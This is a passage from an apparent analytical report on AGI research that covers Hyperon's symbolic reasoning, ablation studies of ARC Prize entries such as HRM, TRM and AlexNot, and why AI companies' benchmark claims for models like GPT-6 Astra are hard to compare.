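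MeTTa works by matching patterns. In one example from Goertzel and colleagues, the graph records that Fritz croaks and eats flies, that anything that does both is a frog, and that frogs are green. When someone asks whether Fritz is green, MeTTa replaces "green" with "frog", then "frog" with the two conditions, and returns "true". When someone asks about Sam, it returns the unanswered question of whether Sam croaks and eats flies, rather than "false". MeTTa can also find Fritz when the question has a blank in place of the name.

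Most real knowledge is uncertain, so Hyperon also has Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN). To estimate what share of A is C by way of B, PLN uses this formula:

s(AC) = s(AB) s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) s(BC))/(1 − s(B))

Suppose 80% of croaking animals are frogs and 90% of frogs are green. Suppose also that 20% of all animals are frogs and 30% of all animals are green. Green frogs are then 18% of all animals, and other green animals are 12%. Since 80% of animals are not frogs, 15% of those are green. PLN's formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.75, so about 75% of croaking animals should be green. NARS would multiply 0.8 by 0.9 and get 0.72, because it does not count green croaking animals that are not frogs. PLN uses more information, but it assumes that croaking frogs are as likely to be green as other frogs, and that the same holds for animals that are not frogs.

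A large graph allows too many inferences to try them all. Even 1,000 facts form 499,500 pairs. EncycloReader's article on OpenCog describes an attention system called ECAN, based on economic theory, that keeps the number of inferences manageable. Each item has some importance, which works like money. Items lose importance while in use (rent), gain it when they help to reach a goal (wages), and pass some of it to related items. If only the 20 most important facts are available for inference, 190 pairs remain.

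In one full cycle, ECAN selects the important items, MeTTa finds the rules that match them, and PLN estimates how likely the conclusions are. The system then adds the conclusions to the graph and rewards the items that were useful. Goertzel and colleagues expect "cognitive synergy" from this arrangement, meaning that when one method gets stuck, another can work on the same problem in a different form.

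### Hyperon's plans and results in 2026

Hyperon now has working software. The ASI Alliance, a group that includes SingularityNET, announced Hyperon's Alpha 1 release at Web Summit in Lisbon. Goertzel called the new AtomSpace and MeTTa "extremely fast and scalable", but the announcement included no speed measurements. Hyperon's developer forum describes MORK, an engine that processes the graph in a computer's main memory, as the part that should make large computations practical.

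The team has also built agents called OmegaClaw, which connect a language model to an AtomSpace. According to the Fetch.ai guide *Build Agentverse agents and connect them to OmegaClaw*, a program of about 200 lines of MeTTa controls the agent. The agent's memory consists of working memory, long-term memory and the AtomSpace. In *Seeding RSI Toward ASI*, an essay written after the AGI-26 conference, Goertzel says that OmegaClaw is not yet an AGI and proposes that teams of these agents should build their own successors.

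| Part of the project | What its developers have shown | What they plan or have not yet tested |
|---|---|---|
| AtomSpace and MeTTa | Alpha software that outsiders can use | Good speed on dense workloads as well as sparse ones |
| Explicit reasoning | PLN and Wang's logic running in MeTTa, available to each agent | Evidence that these make the agents' work better |
| Long-running agents | One agent working with about 60 researchers since February 2026, and another in an online community since April | A measured comparison with ordinary agents |
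| Self-improvement | Preliminary versions | Repeated cycles of adding a mechanism, testing it and keeping it only if it helps |
| Tests of general ability | Written specifications | Ten test environments, including a maze, a robot garden and a virtual science laboratory |

SingularityNET quotes Goertzel as saying his own agents need less intervention than the coding agents he used before. His report is useful because he uses the system daily, but he is also its founder. Because OmegaClaw contains a language model, a proper test would give the same model the same tasks with and without the AtomSpace. Fast Company quotes Goertzel as calling the industry's focus on GPT-style models "a waste of resources", yet an OmegaClaw agent would presumably improve whenever the model inside it did.

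Goertzel's testing plan would address this weakness. When three mechanisms are under study, he wants to test all eight combinations to separate what each mechanism contributes from how they interact. He also wants to replace individual parts of an agent with perfect versions. If an agent gets lost in a maze, for example, testers could give it a perfect map. If it still got lost, they would know that its planning was also at fault.

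Goertzel himself raises the hardest objection, which is that general intelligence might appear only when, say, all 20 mechanisms work together. A team that added them one at a time could then reject a necessary mechanism because it did nothing useful alone, and testing every combination would take more than a million versions. He replies that a good component should help on at least some measures from the start, even if its full benefit comes later. That is plausible for memory or planning, but nobody has shown it for Hyperon's mechanisms. Goertzel calls the whole self-improvement cycle a hypothesis and says it could stall, cost too much or fail to produce synergy.

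Nobody has published results for Soar, ACT-R, NARS or Hyperon comparable to those of frontier models on research mathematics, software engineering or unfamiliar games. Low funding may explain part of the gap, but after four decades the gap is also some evidence that hand-designed memories and rules alone do not easily produce broad competence.

### Language models with symbolic parts

The most successful ideas from cognitive architectures may be those that language-model agents have borrowed. In 2023, Theodore Sumers and colleagues proposed describing these agents in terms of working, procedural, semantic and episodic memory. *Generative Agents*, by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, had already applied some of these ideas in a simulated town. Each of its 25 characters kept a record of events and retrieved memories by recency, importance and relevance. Human judges found the characters less believable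 when the researchers removed parts of this design.

A cognitive architecture can also use a language model as a source of knowledge. James Kirk, Laird and colleagues (2024) connected a language model to a robot running Soar that was learning household tasks such as tidying a kitchen. The model suggested goals for each object. The robot checked whether it could interpret and carry out each suggestion, then prompted the model to repair those that failed. It completed 77–94% of the tasks without human help, and all of them when a person could approve or reject its choices. The language model supplied common sense that would have taken years to write as rules, and Soar's checks caught suggestions that did not fit the kitchen.

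Even a simple search procedure can help a model. Qureshi and colleagues cite an experiment in which GPT-4 solved 4% of a set of puzzles with an ordinary chain of thought and 74% with a program that let it explore several lines of reasoning and backtrack. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger likewise report that a symbolic and a neural system together did better on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles than either did alone.

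Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, wants to connect language models more closely with explicit symbolic procedures. He told the publication Transformer that a language model is like a very dense net, which always has some small holes no matter how finely it is woven. In his view, people have new ideas by changing the graph of concepts in their minds, and a model with fixed weights and architecture can only recombine what it already contains. His company, Unreasonable Labs, raised $13.5 million in March 2026 to combine the two approaches for generating scientific hypotheses.

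The company's early demonstration does not show that the combination is necessary. An engineer asked for a 3D-printed sheet that was strong, flexible and light, and the system suggested a layered structure like a butterfly's wing. Scientists had been publishing papers on such structures for decades. When Transformer's writer and editor gave the problem to Claude Opus 4.8, they thought its answer looked similar, though neither is an expert. OpenAI's recent results on open mathematical problems are a stronger challenge to Cao's theory, because if they count as recombination, then recombination can produce a great deal that is new.

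### Do Astra's notes vindicate symbolic world models?

Marcus considers GPT-6 Astra's shorthand notes on the ARC-AGI-3 games a vindication of symbolic world models. The notes support his claim that symbols are useful, but they are weaker evidence that designers must build a symbolic component into the architecture.

ARC Prize's standard harness supplied no symbolic language, rule engine or model of the game, so Astra produced the notation itself. ARC Prize had seen similar behaviour in other models, though their notes were less precise. A general network that learns to write symbols when they help is more like a person taking notes than like Soar, whose designers decided in advance to represent knowledge as rules.

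This reply is incomplete because OpenAI has not published Astra's design. Marcus complains that outsiders know little about how the system works, so neither side can rule out a special component. He expects Astra to do best in areas where answers can be checked and to have many problems with open-ended tasks. ARC Prize similarly warns that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world.

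Before Astra appeared, Scott Alexander had questioned the need for a separate world-modelling part in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that people have only "complicated messy thought patterns" that come close to a formal model when they work well. If so, an occasional silly mistake would not prove that a machine lacks a necessary part. A more direct test of the symbols' value would be to have Astra play new games with its usual shorthand, with notes in ordinary sentences and with neither. If Astra did clearly better with the shorthand, Marcus would be right about how important symbols are, whatever produced them.

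### Sutton's Bitter Lesson

The most influential general argument against hand-designed knowledge is Richard Sutton's 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton found the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Building human knowledge of a problem into a system helped at first, but general methods that could use more computation later did better. He wrote that search and learning are the two methods that seem to scale without limit, and he recommended building systems that can make discoveries rather than systems that contain what people have already discovered.

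Medical programs of the 1970s show why built-in knowledge is limited. Transformer describes how researchers interviewed doctors about bacterial infections and turned the answers into hundreds of if-then rules. These rules left out any expertise the doctors could not put into words. TacAir-Soar had the same weakness, since its programmers had to write new rules for each new kind of mission.

Sutton's "bitter lesson" applies less clearly to symbols that a system learns itself. Soar forms new rules from experience, NARS starts with almost no facts about the world, and Goertzel says he found the idea of entering all human knowledge by hand absurd. People still designed how these systems represent knowledge and make inferences, which Sutton might consider too much human design. Search, one of the two methods he recommends, often works on explicit symbols, as it did in the chess programs he praises.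 Lean's proof checker is also symbolic, and language models have become more useful in mathematics by working with it.

Sutton's argument is a generalisation from history, so it can't prove that every built-in structure will lose. The transformer is itself a human design, and adding computation to older networks was not enough to produce its advantages. The argument is still a good reason to ask whether a proposed component will become more useful as computation grows. A checker or a searchable memory probably will, because a stronger model can submit harder proofs or write better queries, but a fixed list of rules will not.

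## Which component did the work: evidence from the ARC competitions

The yearly ARC Prize competitions let outsiders test whether a design needs a particular component by removing it. Entries run offline on the data-science site Kaggle, within fixed limits on hardware and time, and all attempt the same hidden puzzles or games. Entrants must publish their code to receive prize money, according to *ARC-AGI-3*, so anyone can change one part of a winning system and run it again.

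Comparisons between products are weaker evidence about design because several things usually change at once. For example, *ARC Prize 2025* reports that a harness from Poetiq raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54%. The cost per puzzle also rose from $0.81 to $31, so the scores alone don't show how much of the gain came from a better method rather than from spending 38 times as much.

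Kaggle's limits apply only to the run itself, not to training done beforehand. According to NVIDIA, the 2025 winner, NVARC, entered a 4-billion-parameter language model that it had already fine-tuned, and it relied heavily on synthetic puzzles. A rival with a better architecture could have lost because it had less training data. An ablation avoids this problem because it changes only one component.

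The names of the test sets are easy to confuse. The public evaluation set is online with its answers. During the competition, Kaggle's public leaderboard shows scores on a hidden "semi-private" set, not the public one. The final ranking uses scores on a fully private set.

### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues' *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a network, HRM, with only 27 million weights that solves puzzles without writing a chain of thought. The design takes its inspiration from the brain, where some regions work on slower timescales than others. A fast module, L, works out details, and a slow module, H, is meant to hold the overall plan. Each module has an internal state z, which is a list of numbers, and updates it by these rules:

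z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) at every second step

Here x is the puzzle's input grid, and f_L and f_H are small transformers. One pass consists of the updates L, L, H, L, L, H, after which the network reads its answer from H's state. It can then start another pass from its current states, up to 16 passes in total, and it learns when to stop. Training compares the network's answer with the correct one after every pass and adjusts the weights each time, a method Wang and colleagues call deep supervision. Each transformer has four layers, so 16 passes of six updates amount to a network 384 layers deep.

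Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, ahead of OpenAI's o3-mini at 34.5% and Claude 3.7 at 21.2%. HRM's score came from the public evaluation set, but the other two figures match those Chollet and colleagues give for the semi-private set. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that HRM scored 32% on 100 semi-private puzzles. On that set, then, HRM was slightly behind o3-mini.

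A gap of 2.5 points means little on 100 puzzles, where the standard error is nearly 5 points. ARC Prize did not treat the drop from about 41% to 32% as proof of overfitting, because nobody had matched the two sets for difficulty. It called 32% impressive for such a small model. HRM scored 2% on ARC-AGI-2, where Chollet and colleagues generally do not treat scores below 5% as meaningful.

### Taking HRM apart

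ARC Prize then changed HRM one part at a time and measured the effect on the public evaluation set.

| Change | Effect on score |
|---|---|
| Replace both modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | At most about 5 points lower |
| Allow two passes instead of one | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes instead of one | About double |
| Train with up to 16 passes but answer after one | More than 15 points higher than training with one pass |
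| Train only on the 400 evaluation puzzles, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 300 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Almost no change |

The hierarchy that gave HRM its name mattered little. The ordinary transformer performed nearly as well with untuned settings, and HRM's greater use of computation may explain part of the remaining gap. Repeated refinement mattered far more, mainly during training. A network trained with many passes gave much better answers even when it had only one pass to answer.

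The result with 400 puzzles depends on an unusual feature of HRM. A person attempting an ARC puzzle can see its solved examples, but HRM receives only the new input grid and an identifier for the puzzle, which the network turns into an embedding, or list of numbers. It has to learn what each identifier means by training on that puzzle's examples. The answers to the test grids stay hidden, so this isn't cheating. However, HRM can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on, and the official test run took more than nine hours because it included the training.

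Most of HRM's score therefore came from fitting the network to the puzzles it would be tested on. ARC Prize suspected that training on each puzzle separately would lower the score to about 21%, the result of an earlier system, CompressARC, which has only 76,000 weights and starts from scratch on every puzzle. If so, about half of HRM's score came from each puzzle's own examples and half from training on other puzzles.

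### A smaller recursive network

*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the hierarchy altogether. Its Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single two-layer network with 7 million weights. It stores a current answer, y, and working notes, z, as numbers. The network revises z six times, using the puzzle, the current answer and the old notes, and then uses z to revise y. It runs this cycle three times in each pass, for up to 16 passes. One pass therefore applies the two layers 21 times, making it 42 layers deep, compared with 24 for HRM.

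TRM scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, compared with 40% and 5% for HRM. Jolicoeur-Martineau ran her main ablations on very hard Sudoku puzzles.

| Version | Accuracy on Sudoku |
|---|---|
| TRM | 87.4% |
| Separate networks for notes and answer, as in HRM | 82.4% |
| Four layers and fewer repetitions | 79.5% |
| With attention, which the best Sudoku version leaves out | 74.7% |
| Two rounds of two revisions, instead of three rounds of six | 73.7% |
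| HRM's shortcut for calculating weight changes | 56.5% |
| HRM | 55.0% |

The largest difference came from how the two models calculate weight changes during training. To save memory, HRM calculates them from only the last update of each module. This shortcut relies on the assumption that the modules' states have almost stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau found that they had not. TRM instead traces the error back through a whole round of revisions. When TRM was trained with HRM's shortcut, it lost most of its advantage.

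These results explain TRM's success on Sudoku better than its success on ARC. The version with attention scored 12.7 points lower on Sudoku, yet it has 7 million weights, the same number as Jolicoeur-Martineau's reported ARC model. A component such as attention may hurt performance on one kind of puzzle but help on another. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) also considered it unclear how much the architecture, test-time compute and task-specific knowledge each contributed to the ARC score.

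### An ordinary transformer with the same score

*44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, by the independent developer Mithil Vakde, reports the same level of performance without recursion. Its eight-layer transformer was trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one consumer graphics card. The model scored 44% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1 and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. One percentage point on the ARC-AGI-1 set is four puzzles, so the model practically tied with TRM.

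Vakde's ablations suggest that the way the model represents a puzzle affects its score. Each cell normally has a position in three dimensions, and treating the cells as one long line lowered the score to 24%. Removing the embedding for each puzzle also lowered it to 24%. Training on each puzzle separately gave 20%, which supports ARC Prize's guess about HRM.

The losses from these three changes are 20, 20 and 24 points, which add up to more than the whole score of 44, so they can't be separate contributions to it. Each component is useful partly because the others are there, and an ablation measures only what a component adds to one particular system.

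Vakde's result doesn't contradict ARC Prize's finding that refinement helped HRM a great deal, because Vakde used different data and a different training method. The result shows that a system can reach 44% without recursion, but recursion may still help HRM or TRM. Vakde argues that recursion's only confirmed benefit is to allow more computation without moving more weights through memory. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) gives recurrence more credit, citing analyses that attribute HRM's gains largely to recurrence rather than hierarchy.

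Vakde also objects to calling TRM a model with 7 million weights, because training adjusts more than 100 million further weights in the puzzle embeddings. HRM, for example, trained on 960 puzzles with up to 1,000 altered copies of each, which makes nearly a million identifiers. Embeddings of only 100 numbers per identifier would add about 96 million weights. Few of these weights are active on any one puzzle, but they store information about individual puzzles, so the small published figures understate how much these models need to store.

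All three systems scored 40–45% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-1. These scores are reasonably comparable with one another, but HRM scored lower on hidden puzzles, which suggests that they shouldn't be compared with hidden-set scores.

### AlexNot: program search without a neural network

AlexNot, by Case and Danger, has no neural network. It searches for a short program that turns each example's input grid into its output. It maintains a population of programs, changes them, and keeps the better ones. Hand-written pattern matchers guide the search with basic concepts such as movement, counting and sameness.

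A program's score is its length plus the number of bits needed to correct its errors, and lower is better. Suppose one program takes 20 bits and reproduces every example, while another takes 12 bits but needs 15 more to correct the cells it gets wrong. The first is better because its total is 20 bits rather than 27. AIXI is also based on a preference for short explanations, but here the set of programs is small enough for an ordinary computer to search.

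AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation set of ARC-AGI-2. It used 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per puzzle and cost $0.000035 per puzzle, or less than half a cent for 120 puzzles. Case and Danger compare this with the top three scores of 2025, the lowest of which was 12.64%. The comparison favours AlexNot because those scores came from the fully private set, whereas designers of pattern matchers can look at public puzzles. But AlexNot's cost was more than 5,000 times lower, which is too large a difference for this to explain.

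Symbolic search alone doesn't guarantee such a result. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026) presents another system that evolves symbolic programs. It solved 110 of the 400 public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, or 27.5%, with more than an hour per puzzle, and did worse on ARC-AGI-2. An earlier plain transformer that Vakde describes in *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* also scored 27.5% on the same set, though it has almost nothing in common with the symbolic system.

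Because AlexNot finishes all 240 hidden puzzles in under five minutes, Case and Danger could also run NVARC's neural solver within Kaggle's time limit. The combination scored 31.53% on the leaderboard. NVARC had won the 2025 competition with 24.03%, but that score was on the private set, so the 7.5-point difference doesn't reliably measure what AlexNot added. Running NVARC alone on the same leaderboard would give a direct comparison. The result is still consistent with the two methods solving partly different puzzles, in which case a fast second method is worth having even if it is weaker overall.

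### The 2026 results

ARC Prize announced its 2026 results on December 4. According to Faisal, four teams passed the 85% Grand Prize threshold on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Yi-Chia Chen, who competed as Fields Model, came first with 91.25%. EconoTimes' *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) also reports that Chen won the Grand Prize.

| Entry | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 | Source of the score |
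|---|---|---|---|
| NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.03% | – | Private set |
| Fields Model | 91.25% | Second place | Final ranking |
| Tufa Labs | Second place | 72.56% | Final ranking |
| Frieder | 87.22% | 75.56% | Public leaderboard |
| A 76-million-weight model trained from scratch | 35.69% | – | Public leaderboard |
| AlexNot with NVARC | 31.53% | – | Public leaderboard |

A year earlier, *ARC Prize 2025* had judged that engineering was now the main obstacle to higher accuracy on ARC-AGI-2, while better efficiency still needed new ideas. The rise from 24% to 91% fits the claim about accuracy. Faisal credits symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation for the year's progress, but better open models may also have contributed a great deal. The 76-million-weight model scored higher than the 2025 winner with about one-fiftieth as many weights, although on a different hidden set, so not all of the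 progress depended on large pretrained models. But it finished more than 50 points behind the best systems.

The June prizes for ARC-AGI-3 give a clearer view of what the entrants themselves thought had worked. ARC Prize's account of these milestone prizes describes three designs:

- **The Duck**, by Tufa Labs, came first. An open model with 27 billion weights writes and runs Python code to study the game. It sees the board both as an image and as text, and deletes its oldest messages as it goes.
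- **Reki** came second. It shows recent images of the board to a 31-billion-weight model, which returns a short plan and up to four actions. Separate rules favour clicks on small, button-like objects.
- **forge** came third. It uses the same basic method as Reki and adds optional machinery for generating several actions and choosing among them.

Tufa Labs found that hand-made tools made The Duck worse, and attributed its gains to better base models and the use of images. The best run of forge had all its extra components switched off. These reports support Sutton's warning about hand-designed components, though tools that hinder the particular models these teams used might help others.

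A simplified harness also did well in *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol scored 85.1% with it on the 25 public games, compared with 13.3% in ARC Prize's own test. The researchers replaced an earlier team of six specialised agents with a single agent and 50 lines of instructions. This suggests that six separate agents were unnecessary, but the new framework did much of what the old system's code had done.

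However, both Sol scores come from public games. The creator of forge warned that tests on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard scores. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) calls the private games the decisive test of whether its tools are general or have adapted to the public games.

### No Silver Bullets

Frieder's system performed well on both leaderboards, and his title, *No Silver Bullets*, sums up his explanation. For ARC-AGI-2, several agents work independently on each puzzle, writing programs to transform the grids and testing them on the examples. A refiner agent then inspects their solutions and revises the answers. For ARC-AGI-3, each agent relies on its own notes about the game.

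Much of the design exists to make a large language model fit on competition hardware. The model has 176 billion weights, which would take up 352 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, but only 66 gigabytes at three bits each. Frieder removed some of the model's experts and stored the rest at three bits per weight. Rounding weights this coarsely damages a model, so he trained the compressed version to imitate the original.

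The system also has to work quickly, because it is limited to four graphics cards and twelve hours for ARC-AGI-2, and one card and nine hours for ARC-AGI-3. A small helper model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster than having the large model produce them one at a time. Frieder trained the helper on records of the agents' earlier work. He also used such records for reinforcement learning, and one of his selected entries in each competition used the resulting weights. The ARC-AGI-3 entry switched to those weights after six hours.

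These choices depend on one another. Compression makes room for several agents to work at once, and faster writing lets each agent test more ideas before time runs out. The refiner then has more solutions to choose from. Frieder therefore credits many complementary choices in design, training and inference.

Simple ablations could be misleading here. Removing the three-bit compression would reduce the score to zero because the model would no longer fit in memory, but that would not show that compression is the source of its reasoning. Replacing a component with a reasonable alternative, such as a smaller model that needs no compression, would be more informative. Testing every combination of ten such choices would take about 17 months on one machine, at twelve hours a run.

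### From small puzzles to general systems

François Chollet, who created the ARC puzzles, wrote that passing the first version shows some ability to adapt to unfamiliar problems but "says rather little about how intelligent your system is" (quoted in Willison, 2025). ARC puzzles use small grids and have definite answers, and a system can check a proposed rule against the examples before using it.

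Systems that do well on one ARC test have often done poorly even on the next. Chollet and colleagues report that the winning system of 2024 scored 56% on ARC-AGI-1 but 2.5% on ARC-AGI-2. On ARC Prize's current list, Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Other models, including GPT-6.2, do well on all three, so the tests have something in common. Still, a design's rank on grid puzzles is a poor guide to how it will handle an unfamiliar game, and presumably a worse guide to how it will perform in an office job.

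A more basic limitation of HRM is that it needs training before it can attempt any new puzzle. A general assistant can't stop for hours of training whenever someone asks it an unfamiliar question. Wang and colleagues told ARC Prize that earlier versions with larger collections of ARC-like puzzles had worked well when given examples as input. Using examples this way would remove the limitation, but ARC Prize did not repeat those experiments.

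Refinement is more likely than hierarchy to carry over. Systems that otherwise have little in common use it. HRM makes repeated passes, AlexNot evolves programs, Frieder's system has a refiner, and language models correct themselves in their chains of thought. But all of them had correct answers to learn from or examples to check against, and many real tasks offer neither. It is also unclear whether HRM's form of refinement would help a large model that already reasons in writing. Researchers could test this by training two language models on the same data with the same total computation, one with repeated internal passes and one without, and comparing them on tasks other than puzzles.

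## Why developers' claims are hard to compare

Developers of the strongest commercial models publish scores but keep most of the design secret, so outsiders can't take the models apart to see which components matter, as they can with a prize-winning ARC entry. The scores are also hard to compare because companies often obtain them under different conditions.

### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-6 Astra

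OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra includes dozens of benchmark results but very little about the model's design. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, reveals more about its design even if its developer publishes nothing else.

| | GPT-6 Astra, from its launch post | An open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Not stated | Visible in the downloaded files |
| Size | Not stated | Anyone can count the weights |
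| Training data | No sources or amounts, only "targeted training for professional environments" | Secret unless the developer publishes it |
| Memory | Compaction; in Codex, also notes and a searchable history | Depends on the harness the user chooses |
| Reasoning | Adjustable effort; some of the reasoning stays hidden | Users can read every token the model writes |

OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment", but doesn't mention a new architecture or estimate how much each bet contributed. The main public figure for the training hardware comes from Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip supplier Nvidia, who wrote that OpenAI had trained Astra on "100K+" chips in racks of 72. If the figure counted racks, they would hold 7.2 million chips, as The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026)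 points out. Huang almost certainly meant 100,000 chips, or about 1,400 racks. Readers can't work out how much computation the training took without knowing how long the chips ran.

Companies have a commercial reason for this secrecy, since a rival could copy a good idea within months. But it prevents outsiders from determining how much a design contributed to a score. Suppose a company's old model scores 60% on a test and its new one scores 80%, but the company changed the architecture, the training data, the reinforcement learning problems and the harness. There are 16 possible combinations of the old and new versions of these four components, and the public sees results for only two. Measuring what the new architecture added would require at least one more run, with everything else held fixed.

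In the spring of 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called the debate about how far text models can go settled, saying "it is going to go to AGI" (Big Technology, *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*). Astra's results support him only if Astra is the same kind of model as its predecessors. Gary Marcus, who thinks AI needs explicit symbols, can cite the same results for his view, and OpenAI has not published enough to show which of them is right.

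### Harness, effort and cost

OpenAI's launch table lists Astra at 99.9% on the ARC-AGI-3 games and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 30.2%. Astra ran with OpenAI's own memory settings, according to a footnote, but Opus 5 had no such help. The makers of Strands Agents, an open-source toolkit for building agents, later ran Opus 5 in their own harness and reported a score of 99.95%. Astra's lead therefore depends on which Opus 5 score is used.

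| Conditions | Astra | Opus 5 | Astra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's launch table | 99.9% | 30.2% | 69.7 points |
| ARC Prize's standard harness for both | 62.7% | 30.2% | 32.5 points |
| A more helpful harness for each | 99.9% | 99.95% | None |

The second comparison is the fairest of the three. The Strands result is part of a product's advertising, and it would be weak evidence if it came from the public games, because developers can study those in advance.

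Reasoning effort also varies. Each score in OpenAI's table is the model's maximum at any effort setting, and taking a maximum favours lucky runs. If a model's true score is 60% at each of six settings and chance moves each result by about 2 points (one standard deviation), the best of the six will average about 62.5%. A company that tests more settings than its rival gains a small advantage from this alone.

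A model that scores higher can also cost more to use. According to TNW, the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Astra's price per token was two and a half times Sol's, but a task at maximum effort cost only 75% more, so Astra must have used roughly 30% fewer tokens per task. Whether Astra is worth the extra cost depends on the task. Its score was 2.3 times Sol's on AutomationBench, a test of professional tasks, which would more than justify paying 75% more. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, its score was only 1.1 times Sol's.

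Comparing costs with people is harder still. Astra's best run cost about 27 times as much per game as ARC Prize paid a human tester for an attempt. ARC Prize also estimates that the energy a tester's brain used per game would cost 0.067 cents as electricity, and Astra's run cost about 500,000 times that. Neither comparison is quite fair, because a tester's fee pays for a person's time, while Astra's price covers hardware and profit as well as power.

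### Exposure to test material

ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but its training data might have included descriptions of the flaws or even finished attacks. OpenAI therefore built a second version using flaws from the previous three months.

| Test | Astra | Sol |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 100% | 78.5% |
| ExploitBench, flaws from June to August 2026 | 39.0% | 5.5% |

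Both models did far worse on the recent flaws. A plausible explanation is that the older flaws appeared in their training data, but the recent flaws may also be harder to exploit. Researchers could test these explanations on an older model that finished training before either set of flaws became public. If it did equally badly on both sets, training data would be the better explanation.

The newer test also makes Astra's progress look larger. Astra scored 1.3 times as high as Sol on the original test and seven times as high on the recent flaws. The original test had become too easy to show the full improvement, and Astra's perfect score on it overstated its ability. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the 39%, which is much less flattering than 100%.

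### Which scores a company reports

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, and GDPval tests such work with tasks from 44 occupations. EconoTimes notes that OpenAI's announcement included no GDPval score for Astra. The omission doesn't prove that the score was bad, but TNW reports that Astra scored around 80 Elo points lower than the previous model on Artificial Analysis's own test of economically important tasks. A gap of that size means that the higher-rated model wins about 61% of the time. Astra gained about as much on another test, which covers long professional tasks.

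OpenAI's table includes some unfavourable results, with Anthropic's Fable 5.1 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam and on Artificial Analysis' overall index. But many cells for rival models are blank, and three of the science tests compare Astra only with OpenAI's own Sol. Some tests are internal, so outsiders can't repeat them.

Two tests can use the same name for what they measure and give very different results for the same model. On OpenAI's internal test, Astra's hallucination rate was 4.2%, down from 12.2% for Sol. On Artificial Analysis' knowledge test, it was 51%, down from 92%. Both tests showed a large improvement, but if one company reported 4.2% from the first test and another reported 51% from the second, readers couldn't tell which company's model hallucinates more.

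### Figures that changed after launch

TNW reports that Fortune's Emily Forlini compared archived copies of the Astra post and found that OpenAI had changed five figures after publication. Astra's hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Fable 5.1's score on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, so Astra's lead went from 9.8 points to 19.6 and then to 14.6. Sol's score on the recent software flaws rose from 5.5% to 11.5%, which reflected a level of reasoning OpenAI does not sell. Two of Anthropic's scores on a medical test also rose.

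The changes to the hallucination rate and the FrontierMath score made Astra look better, while the other three reduced its lead, so the pattern is more mixed than TNW's description that it "runs mostly one way". A sixth discrepancy has a simpler explanation. The draft that journalists received before launch gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches its score at maximum effort in ARC Prize's table. The published 99.9% is its score at high effort, two settings lower.

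OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford are more critical, and call it "benchmaxxing" when a company reruns a test under different conditions until the score improves. They also found that the model's system card, its technical document, did not give the number of items in the hallucination test. This matters because the difference between 4% and 2% is two answers on a test of 100 items and 200 answers on a test of 10,000. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI defended late changes as routine, since the model, the harness and the grading are all still changing in the last hours before a launch. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure. Doing so would be easy and would settle most arguments about motive.

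### Credit for another model's work

Within days of Astra's launch, OpenAI also announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports OpenAI's own account, in which a more capable internal model, rather than Astra, found the proof and Astra then put it into a form a computer could check.

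Formalising a proof is difficult, but it takes a different skill from finding one. The result is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI's methods can achieve, but much weaker evidence about the product it sells. The 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October also came from an unreleased model. Anyone judging an architecture by such results knows even less about the system that produced them than about Astra.

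### The September 2026 statements that AGI is here

At a briefing on September 3, 2026, Brockman described Astra's launch as the start of an "AGI era". He said in an interview, "For me personally, I do think we're there", but left others to decide for themselves. Huang wrote on X on September 6, "AGI has arrived."

Nvidia sold OpenAI the chips for Astra and had invested $30 billion in the company in February. On the day of Huang's post, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay arguing that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Huang's statement could still be true despite his interest in the outcome. The bigger problem is that nobody can test it, because he gave no definition.

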